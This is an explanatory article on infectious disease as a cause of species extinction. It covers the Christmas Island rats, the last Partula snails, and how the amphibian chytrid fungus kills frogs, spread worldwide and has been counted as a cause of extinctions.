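Christmas Island, which covers 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean, once had two native rats, Maclear's rat (*Rattus macleari*) and the bulldog rat (*Rattus nativitatis*). Collectors described them as abundant in 1887. Black rats came ashore in 1899, apparently from a ship called the *Hindustan*, and both native species seem to have been extinct by 1908. Shortly before Maclear's rat disappeared, people saw sick ones crawling along footpaths. The parasitologist H. E. Durham, who visited the island at the time, suspected that fleas had carried a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, from the black rats to the native ones.

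A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested this idea on 21 museum skins (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean) Correlates with Introduced Infectious Disease*, 2008). They cut about a square inch from each skin, choosing patches with visible blood vessels where they could, and looked for trypanosome DNA.

| Rats | Skins tested | Trypanosome DNA found | Confirmed by both laboratories |
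|---|---|---|---|
| Black rats | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Supposed hybrids | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Maclear's rats | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Bulldog rats (before 1899) | 3 | 0 | – |

Five of the six positive samples exactly matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of rats, and the sixth differed by a small deletion. The team also ruled out that the native rats had vanished by interbreeding with the introduced rats, because every supposed hybrid turned out to be a black rat with unusual fur.

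Both laboratories confirmed infection in only one Maclear's rat, an animal in which Durham had reported trypanosomes. The parasite therefore almost certainly reached this species, although the firm evidence comes from a single skin.

The comparison of samples from before and after the black rats arrived in 1899 is weak evidence. Wyatt and colleagues had no Maclear's rat from before 1899 and no bulldog rat from after it, so they were comparing two different species, although McCallum and colleagues' 2024 review describes specimens of both species from both periods. There were also only three skins from before 1899, all of which tested negative, while a third of the later skins tested positive. If infection had been just as common before 1899, all three early skins would still have tested negative about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ = 0.30. Bringing that below 5% would take eight negative skins.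 Wyatt and colleagues did recover rat DNA from all three, so the skins were not too decayed to test, though scarcer parasite DNA could still have been lost.

Nobody can now find out whether *T. lewisi* killed Maclear's rats. Most black rats survive infection, although it can kill pregnant females or end their pregnancies. A species with no history of exposure might well fare worse, but that is an inference from other species. The tests could also detect only trypanosomes and their close relatives, so they would have missed any other microbe that came with the black rats.

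The obvious alternative explanation is competition or predation by the black rats. Wyatt and colleagues respond that black rats live alongside the smaller Pacific rat on eight of the Marshall Islands, in some cases probably for centuries. They add that Christmas Island's native shrew, which should not be susceptible to a rat trypanosome, was still alive in 1985. The argument from the shrew is now weaker, because the species was among those confirmed extinct in 2025, according to A-Z Animals' *Think Extinction Is Rare?*. The island has lost nearly 80% of its endemic mammals and lizards, according to the Spanish research centre CREAF (2026), and something other than rat trypanosomes must have contributed to most of those losses.

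The speed of the loss is better evidence for disease. Rats breed fast and adapt easily, so they should be hard to wipe out, yet both species disappeared within nine years. Together with the sick animals on the paths, this makes an epidemic the most likely main cause for Maclear's rat, in which the parasite was at least found. There is no direct evidence that the bulldog rat was infected. MacPhee and Greenwood, who both worked on the 2008 study, still regard it as the only study that meets suitable standards for naming disease as the primary cause of a mammal's extinction.

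### The last colony of Partula turgida

The last known members of *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian snail, died at London Zoo. The evidence about these last deaths is excellent, but little suggests that disease caused the species' earlier decline. In *Extinction of a species of land snail due to infection with a microsporidian parasite* (1998), Cunningham and Daszak described the post-mortems and identified the cause of death as *Steinhausia*, a microsporidian (a single-celled parasite that lives inside its host's cells). They believed theirs was the first definitive report of an infectious disease causing a species' extinction.

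Few people dispute that the parasite killed the last *Partula turgida*, but there is more doubt about how much of the extinction it explains. People had deliberately introduced a predatory snail, *Euglandina rosea*, to Polynesia, and it wiped out wild *Partula* across whole islands. *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 1988) recorded that every species of the genus on that island was already extinct in the wild. Schloegel and colleagues also name an introduced predator as the primary cause of *P. turgida*'s disappearance from its natural habitat. The extinction counts as one caused by infection under their definitions only because the infection killed the last surviving snails.

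MacPhee and Greenwood also object that nobody had recorded which parasites the snails carried when they were healthy, so *Steinhausia* may have been in the colony all along. They add that such a small group could easily have died out for some other reason, and that *Steinhausia* is not known to seriously threaten any wild population of bivalves, the shellfish in which it is better known.

The species of the captive snails is uncertain. The Wikipedia article *Partula turgida* identifies them as *Partula clarkei*, which keepers had mistaken for *P. turgida*, but gives no citation for this. The article *Partula clarkei* cites a separate 2017 Red List entry for that species. If the correction is right, the post-mortem findings are still valid, but accounts of how *P. turgida* disappeared from the wild may describe the wrong species.

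### How often assessors name disease

Most later work cites the count by Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) in *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment*. They counted the plants and animals on the Red List for which assessors had named infectious disease as a contributing cause. Disease was named for 31 of the 833 extinctions recorded since 1500 (3.7%) and for 223 of the 2,852 critically endangered species (about 8%).

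These cases are concentrated in a few groups. Amphibians made up about three-quarters of the critically endangered species with disease as a listed threat. Assessors had linked disease to the extinction or local loss of 18 birds, 16 of them Hawaiian. The worldwide total would therefore change if assessors changed their minds about avian malaria in Hawaii.

Smith and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence for disease behind the entries for the vast majority of the 223 critically endangered species. Heard, Smith and Ripp repeated the analysis for amphibians four years later and found little progress.

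*Increased threat of disease as species move towards extinction* (Heard, Smith and colleagues, 2013) used the 2011 Red List to compare amphibians, birds and mammals in categories from Least Concern to Extinct. Overall, assessors listed disease as a threat to a larger share of species in the categories closer to extinction, though the pattern varied between groups. Disease was rarely the only threat, and species that faced other threats were more likely to have disease listed too. The overall trend fits the theory that disease can more easily wipe out small populations. It could also be partly an artefact, because vets are more likely to examine a dead animal if its species is rare.

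More recent counts seldom list disease separately. The Red List groups it with invasive species, so the same total can include both pathogens and invasive animals. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* cites a tally in which invasive species were one driver in 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. In 2025 Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona analysed 912 extinctions from the past 500 years. They most often linked island extinctions to invasive species, and found habitat loss to be the most important cause on continents, according to Stolte (2025), *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Their island examples are predators and competitors such as rats, pigs and goats. *Evolving conservation* reports that the list of known extinctions had grown to about 927 species by 2025, but nobody appears to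 have repeated the 2006 count of diseases for the longer list.

### Two readings of a low figure

A figure below 4% could mean that disease really causes few extinctions. *Pathogens and planetary change* presents roughly this view, that an epidemic is unlikely to drive a species extinct without other threats, apart from exceptions such as small island populations.

The other reading is that disease is common but researchers rarely look for it. MacPhee and Greenwood, Schloegel and colleagues, and McCallum and colleagues all argue that the record underestimates it. A parasite is harder to spot than a bulldozed forest because it leaves few traces and often acts alongside a more obvious threat. Some losses are also indirect. A wasting disease destroyed so much Atlantic eelgrass that the eelgrass limpet, a small sea snail that depended on it, died out. The limpets never caught the disease, so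 post-mortems on them would not have detected it.

Both readings are probably partly right. Many of the 833 species disappeared before anyone could have tested them, so the share of extinctions attributed to disease is likely too low. The share for critically endangered species may be too high, since assessors often list disease as a precaution. The total also depends heavily on a single disease. One disputed estimate puts extinctions from the chytrid fungus Bd alone at more than 70, over twice the number Smith and colleagues counted for all diseases.

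Even a large correction would leave disease as a factor in only a minority of extinctions. If assessors had missed two out of every three extinctions in which disease played a part, the true number would be 93 of 833, or 11%. Successful investigations such as the one on Christmas Island cannot show how often disease contributes to extinction, because researchers chose those species on suspicion of disease. A fairer estimate would require tests on a broad sample of extinct species, including many in which nobody suspects disease, and even those tests would miss most RNA viruses.

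In 2013, Heard and colleagues called for records of the pathogens carried by surviving species, beginning at the first signs of decline or earlier. On Christmas Island, even a small collection of Maclear's rats from before 1899 would have made the comparison far stronger.

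## How does the amphibian chytrid fungus kill, and how did it spread worldwide?

Bd infects only the outer layers of an amphibian's skin. Skin fungi seldom kill other vertebrates, and frogs that died of chytridiomycosis had no consistent damage to their internal organs. For about a decade, biologists knew that the fungus killed frogs but not how.

### From swimming spore to cardiac arrest

An infection begins with a zoospore, a microscopic cell that swims with a single whip-like tail. The zoospore gets inside a skin cell, probably using enzymes that digest protein, and grows into a round capsule (Rosenblum, Voyles and colleagues, 2010, *The Deadly Chytrid Fungus*). The capsule divides into new zoospores and releases them at the skin surface, where they can infect more of the same frog or swim to another one.

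Frogs are unusually vulnerable to skin damage because they take in water and exchange gases and salts through their skin. A frog's blood is saltier than fresh water, so salts leak out and the skin must pump sodium back in. Bd grows mainly on the toes and belly, including the "drink patch" through which some frogs absorb much of their water. Infected skin thickens, erodes and peels.

Voyles, Young and colleagues (2009) traced the remaining steps in *Pathogenesis of chytridiomycosis, a cause of catastrophic amphibian declines*. They infected green tree frogs, a common Australian species, and compared the frogs that fell ill with infected frogs that stayed well and with uninfected frogs. Voyles's doctoral thesis, *Virulence and pathogenesis of chytridiomycosis* (2009), describes the experiments in detail.

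The team mounted belly skin from seven sick and seven uninfected frogs between salt solutions and measured the electric current across it, which reflects how fast charged salt particles are moving. The current was nearly 60% lower in sick frogs, at 27 microamps per square centimetre compared with 65 in uninfected ones. Tests with a drug that blocks sodium channels showed that reduced sodium uptake caused almost all of the difference.

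Blood tests on sick frogs showed the same problem in the whole animal, with sodium down about 20% and potassium down about 50%. Body weight and blood protein barely changed, so the frogs had lost salts rather than diluted their blood with extra water. In an earlier outbreak among captive frogs, infected animals without symptoms had normal salt levels and carried much less fungus than the sick ones.

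Low potassium can disturb the electrical signals that make a heart beat. The team implanted transmitters in five frogs before infecting them, and all five died. In all four usable recordings, the heartbeat slowed and its electrical signal weakened in the last hours, and then the heart stopped.

These measurements alone could not show that salt loss caused the deaths, because many body systems fail in a dying animal. The team therefore fed a salt solution through a tube to six frogs that were too ill to turn themselves over quickly. Nine similar frogs had the tube inserted but received no salts. The treated frogs lived another 32 hours on average, compared with 11 for the others. One treated frog climbed out of the water and two could jump away from a researcher's hand, but all six still died. Akst quotes Voyles's explanation in *Frog fungus disrupts skin function*: "Without treating the skin,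 electrolyte treatments will not prevent death."

The experiment is strong evidence that salt loss contributes to death, at least in this species. But Voyles could not rule out that some salts also left through the kidneys, and nobody had identified which fungal product damages the skin. Liquid filtered from Bd cultures had no effect on healthy skin, but it may have been too dilute. Researchers later cured three terminally ill green tree frogs with salt fluids, warmth and an antifungal dose of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Their recovery is consistent with the salt-loss explanation, but because the treatments were combined, it doesn't show how much the salts contributed.

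### Why Bd remains after the frogs have gone

By 2018 researchers had found Bd in almost 700 of the roughly 1,300 amphibian species they had tested. Rosenblum and colleagues report death rates from 0% to 100% in laboratory infections, depending on the species, the animals' age and the temperature. Protective bacteria on the skin may also help some frogs.

Bd grows in skin that contains keratin, a tough protein. Tadpoles have keratin only in their mouthparts, so the fungus infects them only there. When a tadpole turns into a frog, the rest of its skin becomes keratinised and the infection can spread across the body. In *Chytridiomycosis causes amphibian mortality associated with population declines in the rain forests*, Berger, Speare and colleagues (1998) found the fungus in the mouthparts of three of seven wild Panamanian tadpoles. Biologists had also seen live tadpoles at the affected sites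 after the adults had disappeared. Such tadpoles can keep Bd in a stream for a while, then die of it after they turn into frogs.

Tolerant adults can sustain Bd for longer. American bullfrogs, for example, usually carry heavy infections without falling ill. *Community-Wide Genotyping of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Ecuadorian Forests* describes a pattern that many studies have found, in which Bd arrives, an epidemic follows, and the fungus then persists in reservoir hosts that carry it with few or no symptoms.

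Water clearly carries Bd between hosts, but the fungus may not survive there for long without a host. Researchers have found Bd's DNA in ponds and on rocks, but DNA can come from dead cells, and in 2010 Rosenblum and colleagues knew of no conclusive evidence that the fungus persists in the environment.

### The discovery in 1998

Biologists had recorded unexplained losses of amphibians since the 1970s, and the losses were recognised as a global phenomenon at a meeting in 1990, according to *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues, 2018). Many of the losses were in protected forests with no obvious pollution or clearance.

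Berger and colleagues compared the sick and dead frogs from Big Tableland, where the sharp-snouted day frog disappeared, with others from a mass die-off in Panama's Fortuna Forest Reserve. They grew no viruses from either group, and no species of bacteria was present in more than 44% of the sick and dead frogs in any wild group. The fungus in the frogs' skin looked the same on both continents under an electron microscope. Its DNA placed it among the chytrids, which biologists knew from soil, water, plants and invertebrates but had not known to infect vertebrates. Another team independently found a chytrid in dying captive frogs in the United States at about the same time.

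The team then exposed six healthy captive-bred frogs to skin scrapings from a frog that had died of the disease. All six were dying or dead within 18 days. Four other frogs received finely filtered water from infected scrapings, and four received nothing. All eight stayed healthy. The filter would have held back the fungus but let most viruses through, so a virus was an unlikely cause. But the scrapings were not a pure culture, so this preliminary trial did not meet Koch's postulates.

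To find out whether the fungus was new, Berger and colleagues examined 28 preserved frogs collected in Costa Rica and Panama one to ten years before the declines. None was infected. If 10% of frogs had carried a detectable infection, the chance of finding none in a sample of 28 would have been about 5% (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). The fungus was therefore probably rare or absent there before the declines, but the sample was too small to be sure.

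The 1998 paper left two explanations open. People might have introduced the fungus to frogs that had never been exposed to it, or the fungus might already have been widespread and become more dangerous, perhaps because environmental change had weakened its hosts. The difference matters in practice because restricting the movement of animals would do little about a fungus that was already everywhere.

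### The case for Africa

Weldon, du Preez and colleagues (2004), in *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus*, argued that Bd originated in Africa and spread from there in the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. This frog can carry Bd without visible illness, and people shipped it around the world in large numbers. In 1934 researchers discovered that a female clawed frog lays eggs after an injection of urine from a pregnant woman, so the species came to be used as a pregnancy test. South Africa began exporting it the following year. One hatchery sent 3,803 frogs abroad in 1949 and 4,950 in 1970.

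Weldon and colleagues examined the foot webbing of 697 clawed frogs of three species held in southern African museums. They found Bd in 19 of them, or 2.7%. The oldest infected specimen dated from 1938, which was then the earliest known case, and the infection rate had not changed significantly since. They proposed that exported frogs, or the water they lived in, passed the fungus to local amphibians. Other traded species, especially the bullfrog, could then have carried it further.

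Only 19 of the 697 museum specimens were from before 1931. If 2.7% of frogs were infected, a sample of 19 would contain no infected frog about 59% of the time, so the survey is weak evidence on whether Bd had been in Africa for centuries or had arrived recently. The earliest record also depends on where people have looked. Biologists have since found Bd in specimens collected in the United States in 1888 and Mexico in 1894, according to *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico*. *Early 1900s Detection of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Korean Amphibians* reports it in Korea as well.

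Weldon and colleagues listed seven features they expected of the place of origin and found support for six. They did not test the seventh, that Bd should be more genetically diverse there than in the regions it had invaded. A fungus that has lived somewhere for a long time accumulates many variants, and an exported population usually carries only a few.

### The case for East Asia

O'Hanlon and colleagues examined genetic diversity in 234 Bd genomes, 177 of them newly sequenced, from every continent where the fungus was known to occur. The genomes fell into four main lineages, or branches of the family tree.

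| Lineage | Where researchers found it | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| BdGPL (global panzootic lineage) | Worldwide | Deadliest lineage in tests on young toads; implicated in most declines |
| BdCAPE | Africa and some other regions | Less deadly to young toads, but often associated with disease in the field |
| BdASIA-1 | South Korea, the Belgian pet trade and, in a divergent form, Switzerland | No disease in the Korean frogs sampled or the traded animal |
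| BdASIA-2/BdBRAZIL | Brazil's Atlantic Forest and invasive bullfrogs in Korea | Less often associated with disease than BdGPL or BdCAPE |

BdASIA-1 was the most diverse lineage. On average, two of its genomes differed at about three times as many positions as two genomes from any other lineage. It also shared more genetic variants with the rest of the world's Bd, and its pattern of variation suggested that its population had long been stable. The other lineages showed signs of rapid population growth, strong selection or both.

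Bd is widespread in Asia, but nobody has reported an epidemic there, as one would expect if Asian amphibians had evolved alongside it. *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages*, published in March 2026, still describes East Asia as the most likely origin. The main weakness is sampling. The diversity estimate for BdASIA-1 rests on only about eight samples, and researchers have since reported another lineage, BdASIA-3, across Southeast Asia, according to *Hybridization Facilitates Adaptive Evolution in Two Major Fungal Pathogens*. The evidence for Asia over Africa is clearer than the evidence for Korea over the rest of Asia.

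To date BdGPL, O'Hanlon and colleagues used a method called tip-dating. Mutations accumulate over time, so a fungus collected in 2016 should be slightly further from the lineage's common ancestor than one collected in 1998. The size of that difference gives the mutation rate, and the rate shows how far back the ancestor lived. In one stretch of 1.66 million DNA letters, the estimated rate was 7.29 × 10⁻⁷ changes per letter per year, so each line of descent gained

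1,660,000 × 0.000000729 = 1.2 mutations a year.

Chytrids can also exchange DNA, which would make this clock unreliable. The team therefore used only that stretch, where exchange is rare, and the separate DNA of the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures.

| Data | Best estimate for the ancestor of BdGPL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of nuclear DNA | 1898 | 1809–1941 |
| Mitochondrial DNA | 1962 | 1859–1988 |
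| Mitochondrial DNA plus dates of first detection | 1975 | 1939–1989 |

An earlier study had dated BdGPL's common ancestor to about 26,000 years ago, using a mutation rate more than 300 times slower. The new results make that date very unlikely, but they don't narrow it to a single decade. The worldwide spread may also have begun later than the ancestor's date, because the fungus could have stayed in one region for years before anyone shipped it abroad. The museum specimens don't contradict a recent spread, because the Bd found in a frog from 1888 may not have belonged to BdGPL.

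Even if Bd originated in Asia, clawed frogs could have picked it up after it reached Africa and then carried it elsewhere. O'Hanlon and colleagues could not identify the route BdGPL took out of Asia.

### Pets, food and laboratory animals

All four lineages turned up in traded amphibians, and O'Hanlon and colleagues identified ten cases in which traded animals carried a type of Bd from another region. They also found closely related fungi in wild amphibians on different continents, which suggests recent long-distance movement. Some of this movement may be accidental, as when Asian common toads reached Madagascar hidden in mining equipment.

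The trade in laboratory animals has the longest documented history of the three, but carrying Bd to a country is not enough to start an epidemic. In *Chytrid fungus infections in laboratory and introduced Xenopus laevis populations*, Tinsley, Coxhead and colleagues (2015) found Bd in most British laboratory colonies of clawed frogs. They also found it in clawed frogs living wild in Britain, 50 years after their introduction, but found none in the native amphibians that shared the wild frogs' habitat.

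The food trade relies heavily on the American bullfrog, which is well suited to spreading Bd because it tolerates heavy infections, lives at high density on farms and often escapes. Brazil has farmed bullfrogs since the 1930s, according to Agência FAPESP's *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil* (2026). Brazilian bullfrog farms contain BdGPL, BdBRAZIL and hybrids.

O'Hanlon and colleagues could not tell whether the chytrid lineage BdASIA-2/BdBRAZIL had moved from Asia to Brazil or the other way. In *Origin and global spread of an endemic chytrid fungus lineage*, Ribeiro, Ernetti and colleagues (2025) argue that it came from Brazil and spread with bullfrogs. They combined museum records, tests on Brazilian farms and genetic analyses of bullfrogs sold abroad. Vet Candy's *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil* reports that the lineage was in Brazil by 1916,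 two decades before the first bullfrogs arrived, and is common in several native species. SciTechDaily adds that no frog exports are documented from the Asian country where the lineage occurs to the other affected countries.

The argument is plausible, partly because the Korean samples came from introduced bullfrogs. But undocumented shipments are possible, and the 1916 date comes from a 2014 genetic study. O'Hanlon and colleagues had said that a short DNA marker, which does not reliably separate the lineages, probably confused the conclusions about origin in that study and others.

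Even if Ribeiro and colleagues are right, their finding changes the history of only one lineage of the species. BdBRAZIL could have evolved in Brazil from a much older Asian ancestor. *Comparative Genomics Reveals Intra and Inter Species Variation in the Pathogenic Fungus*, a 2025 study, still links most amphibian declines to BdGPL alone. The work by Ribeiro and colleagues matters more as evidence that the food trade can export a regional form of Bd.

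Spreading more Bd lineages could do further harm even where the fungus is already present. The ecologist Karen Lips told The Scientist, in *Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found*, that "maybe one horse got out, but there are other horses in the barn". O'Hanlon and colleagues found three hybrids, including two crosses between BdGPL and BdCAPE in South Africa, so lineages can exchange genes when trade brings them together. Nobody yet knows whether any hybrid will be more dangerous to wild amphibians than BdGPL.

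## How many amphibian species has chytrid fungus wiped out?

The main published estimate is 90 species, from *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019). The Red List classes only 37 amphibian species as Extinct, and some of those died out for other reasons. The figures differ so much because researchers apply different standards for deciding that a species is extinct and for attributing the extinction to the fungus.

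### The 2019 count

The 41 authors worked from the Red List, published papers and the knowledge of amphibian specialists around the world. They sorted species that had declined into five classes: a decline of less than 20%, 20% to 90%, or more than 90%; presumed extinct; and extinct. They attributed a decline to chytridiomycosis if someone had diagnosed fatal infections in the wild or, failing that, if there was evidence that the decline fitted the disease's usual pattern. They often had to rely on such evidence because many of the species had declined before anyone knew the disease existed.

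"Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity," a 2019 paper in *Science*, concluded that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all described amphibians. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd) was responsible for every decline except that of the fire salamander, which was caused by the related *B. salamandrivorans* (Bsal). Three genera of Central and South American frogs, the harlequin frogs (*Atelopus*), robber frogs (*Craugastor*) and Andean water frogs (*Telmatobius*), made up 45% of the severe declines and extinctions.

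| Region | Species in decline |
|---|---|
| Central America, Mexico and the Caribbean | 228 |
| South America outside Brazil | 150 |
| Brazil | 50 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 44 |
| Africa | 14 |
| North America | 10 |
| Europe | 5 |
| Asia | 0 |

The count of zero for Asia fits the evidence that Bd originated there. But Scheele and colleagues warn that biologists know less about amphibian populations in Asia and Africa, so some declines may have gone unrecorded.

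Declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before Bd was discovered. A second, smaller peak followed in the early 2000s, mainly in western South America. *Population dynamics of the critically endangered toad Atelopus cruciger* (2017) still cited an older count that linked the disease to declines and local losses in more than 200 species. The increase to 501 probably reflects wider searching more than new outbreaks, because new declines had become less frequent by 2019.

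### An attempt to reproduce the count

Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) challenged the study in a *Comment* in *Science*, the journal that had published it. They focused on the grade from 1 to 4 that Scheele and colleagues had given each species for the strength of the evidence that the disease had caused its decline. About 58 species had grade 1, which meant expert opinion alone. Some 420 had grade 2 or 3, which meant one or several lines of evidence that fit the disease but didn't prove it, such as other species declining in the same place. Only 23 had grade 4, which meant robust sampling before and after the decline.

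The published data file had four columns for the correlative evidence. Lambert and colleagues found that 451 of the cells in these columns (22%) were blank or contained an unclear answer, such as "likely (no data)". When they recalculated the grades from the four columns, more than half changed, and many species fell from grade 3 to grade 1.

They then checked the references for the 23 species with the best evidence, and for at least 18 of them (more than 75%) they could not clearly reproduce the grade. They also checked 62 grade 3 species for which the file supplied no data, and found problems with most. For 21 species with grade 2 or 3, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion that contained none of the required evidence. They were also concerned about who the experts were. People who have spent years studying a group of frogs have a stake in its decline being taken seriously,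 and may know some kinds of evidence much better than others.

Lambert and colleagues wrote that chytridiomycosis had "irrefutably harmed amphibians" and that the existing evidence already justified action against it. But they objected that nobody could tell from the study which species the disease had affected, or how many. They did not offer a lower figure.

### How well the reply answers the critics

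Scheele and colleagues' *Response to Comment* (2020) argued that Lambert and colleagues had mistaken part of the evidence for all of it. The four columns showed only the published reports for the most common and easily classified kinds of evidence. The grades drew on 454 references and, for some species, on expert judgement. The experts answered structured questions over several rounds and checked one another's assessments. The data file also contained eight worked examples, which Scheele and colleagues said the critics had overlooked.

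This explains how a species could deserve a higher grade than its four cells suggest, so the mismatches do not show that the grades were wrong. But it leaves most of the complaint about reproducibility unanswered, because outside the eight examples a reader still has to guess which references and whose judgement led to a particular frog receiving grade 3.

The reply is more convincing about old papers. Lambert and colleagues had complained that some references contained no relevant data. Scheele and colleagues responded that a paper written before 1998 can still record when and where a species declined, even if its author blamed something else. For example, a 1989 paper on Australia's corroboree frog noted that the frog had declined during a drought. Later research showed that chytridiomycosis had played a part, but the 1989 counts were still useful for dating the decline. This argument does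 not apply to the 21 species for which the evidence is the opinion survey, because that survey appeared in 2016, long after the discovery of Bd.

Scheele and colleagues also pointed out that the stricter method cast doubt on some of the best-documented cases, including the collapse of fire salamanders in northern Europe and the loss of the Chiriqui harlequin frog (*Atelopus chiriquiensis*) in Central America. Biologists had seen mass die-offs of this frog during an outbreak in the 1990s. A method that downgrades such a species is probably measuring the completeness of the data entry as much as what killed the frogs.

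The last main argument for including weakly documented species was fairness between countries. A count that accepted only the best evidence would miss losses in poorer regions, which have less money and staff to monitor wildlife. This is a good reason to include these species, but an equally good reason to report them separately. Accepting weaker evidence has not removed the imbalance, since half of the 501 species counted occur in just four countries.

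Lambert and colleagues had asked for that kind of separation. They objected that the main text of the 2019 paper made the evidence look equally strong for all 501 species, and the reply does not really address this. A related criticism was that mixing strong and weak cases would distort the later analyses. The original paper's statistical models took the strength of evidence into account, which partly answers that criticism. The paper also acknowledges that in some species the disease acted together with habitat loss, changes in climate and invasive species, but it gives no figure for these cases.

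On balance, the critics showed that outsiders cannot reproduce the figure of 501, but not that it is too high. Neither side worked out how many of the 90 reported extinctions would remain under a stricter standard of evidence.

### El Copé, before and after

The best evidence comes from El Copé, a cloud forest in a national park in central Panama, where biologists were already counting frogs when the fungus arrived in 2004. In the 1990s the epidemic was moving through the highlands of Central America at about 30 kilometres a year, and the ecologist Karen Lips expected it to reach El Copé. She began surveys there in 1998, and her team walked 100-metre lines through the forest, recording the species they saw and collecting samples, according to Scientific American's *Amphibians wiped out before they are discovered*.

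The earlier surveys had found 63 species in an area of four square kilometres. Live Science's *Before and After* reports that 25 of them were missing after the epidemic and that none had returned by 2008. Another nine had declined by 85% to 99%. More than half of the known species had vanished or nearly vanished within four years.

Andrew Crawford, Lips and Eldredge Bermingham then used DNA from specimens collected before the epidemic to look for species that biologists had overlooked. Their method, DNA barcoding, compares short stretches of DNA that usually differ between species. They found 11 unnamed species, five of which had already disappeared, bringing the losses to 30 of 74 species, or 41%. According to Mongabay's *30 frog species including 5 unknown to science killed off* (2010), the lost species represented a third of the community's evolutionary history, so the survivors were not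 simply close relatives that could replace them.

This evidence is unusually strong because Lips predicted the epidemic and its rough timing, whereas in most other cases biologists work backwards from a loss. The forest was protected, so clearance is unlikely to explain the declines. *Evolutionary ecology of host competence after a chytrid outbreak* (2023) confirms that Bd was absent from the site before 2004 and that its arrival caused the declines. Any other explanation would require another threat to have struck dozens of species at the same time.

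El Copé is weaker evidence about extinction in the strict sense, because the 30 species were lost locally (Dell'Amore 2010, *30 Amphibian Species Wiped Out in Panama Forest*) and some may survive elsewhere. A few could even survive at El Copé, since surveyors can easily miss a frog that has become a hundred times rarer.

If 15% of the species at one of the best-studied sites in the region had no name, other forests have probably lost frogs that nobody ever described. Scheele and colleagues cite this as a reason to think their global count is too low. The size of the undercount is very uncertain, though, because barcoding can mistake variation within one species for two species, and an unnamed frog missing from four square kilometres may still live nearby.

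### The 2023 assessment

The most complete recent count is the second Global Amphibian Assessment, which Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues (2023) published as *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*. More than 1,000 experts contributed to assessments of 8,011 species for the Red List. The assessment lists 37 species as Extinct and another 185 as Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct), so as many as 222 amphibian species may have gone extinct, from all causes, in the last 150 years.

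Few of the 37 extinctions can be due to Bd. Twenty-three of the species were already extinct by 1980, when the recorded epidemics had barely begun. Ten more were extinct by 2004, and another four by 2022. Two of the latest four, the Chiriqui harlequin frog and the sharp-snouted day frog, disappeared after rapid declines linked to chytridiomycosis. Luedtke and colleagues attribute the other two, a Guatemalan frog and a Guatemalan salamander last seen in the 1970s, to the expansion of farming. Bd could therefore have caused at most 12 of the post-1980 extinctions.

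Possible extinctions are far more numerous, and most date from the years of the epidemics. There were 24 in 1980, 162 in 2004 and 185 in 2022. Rabbs' fringe-limbed treefrog is still listed as possibly extinct rather than extinct, although its last known individual died in captivity in 2016, according to Artensterben's *Amphibians in crisis*.

Luedtke and colleagues also judged which threat had done most to push each species into a worse category. They called this the primary driver.

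| | 1980–2004 | 2004–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Species that moved to a worse category | 482 | 306 |
| Primary driver: disease | 281 (58%) | 69 (23%) |
| Primary driver: habitat loss | 156 (32%) | 112 (37%) |
| Primary driver: climate change | 6 (1%) | 119 (39%) |

In this table, "disease" means chytridiomycosis only. Its share has fallen sharply, partly because many of the most susceptible species had already collapsed by 2004. But it is still the primary driver of most moves into the Possibly Extinct group, accounting for 79% of them before 2004 and 89% since. Climate change more often moves species into the milder categories, and many of those moves reflect projected harm. Habitat loss is the leading threat to amphibians overall, with farming affecting 77% of threatened species and disease only 29%. Disease still accounts for most of the recent disappearances because it more often pushes species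 to the edge of extinction and tends to do its damage faster.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of the extinctions in which the fungus was the main cause. The Possibly Extinct group grew by 138 species between 1980 and 2004 and by 23 afterwards, so

0.79 × 138 + 0.89 × 23 ≈ 130 species.

With IUCN's default probability of 0.70 for such species, that makes about 91 extinctions. The few species formally listed as Extinct would add slightly to this. (The calculation treats the net growth of the group as the number of species that entered it, which is only approximately right.)

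The result is very close to the 90 that Scheele and colleagues reported, but it is weak confirmation because both studies relied on Red List information and shared several authors. The primary drivers are also judgements that a small team made after the event by estimating the relative importance of each documented threat, and no one has confirmed infection in many of the species. Lambert and colleagues' complaint about undocumented opinion could apply here too.

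The totals have barely changed since the 2023 paper. The 2025 Red List had 187 possibly extinct amphibians, two more than the paper did. Artensterben's *2026* (2026) lists 15 animals that the July 2026 update added as extinct, none of them amphibians: they were mammals, fish, snails and an insect.

### Frogs that turned up again

Some species feared extinct have since been found alive. Harlequin frogs, small and often brightly coloured toads of Central and South America, were hit particularly hard by the epidemics. By 2017, at least 40 of their 97 described species had not been seen since the early 1990s. *Harlequin frog rediscoveries provide insights into species persistence* (Jaynes et al., 2022) reports between 18 and 32 rediscovered species, based on fieldwork and a literature review. That is 25% to 37% of the harlequin frogs that biologists had thought possibly extinct.

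One of them, the longnose harlequin frog, turned up during a four-day survey of Ecuador's Intag region, where the fungus is still present, according to Re:wild's *Rediscovering Hope for the Longnose Harlequin Frog*. Another Red List update reported that four amphibians listed as Extinct or Possibly Extinct had reappeared in Colombia and Ecuador (Discover Wildlife's *IUCN Red List update*).

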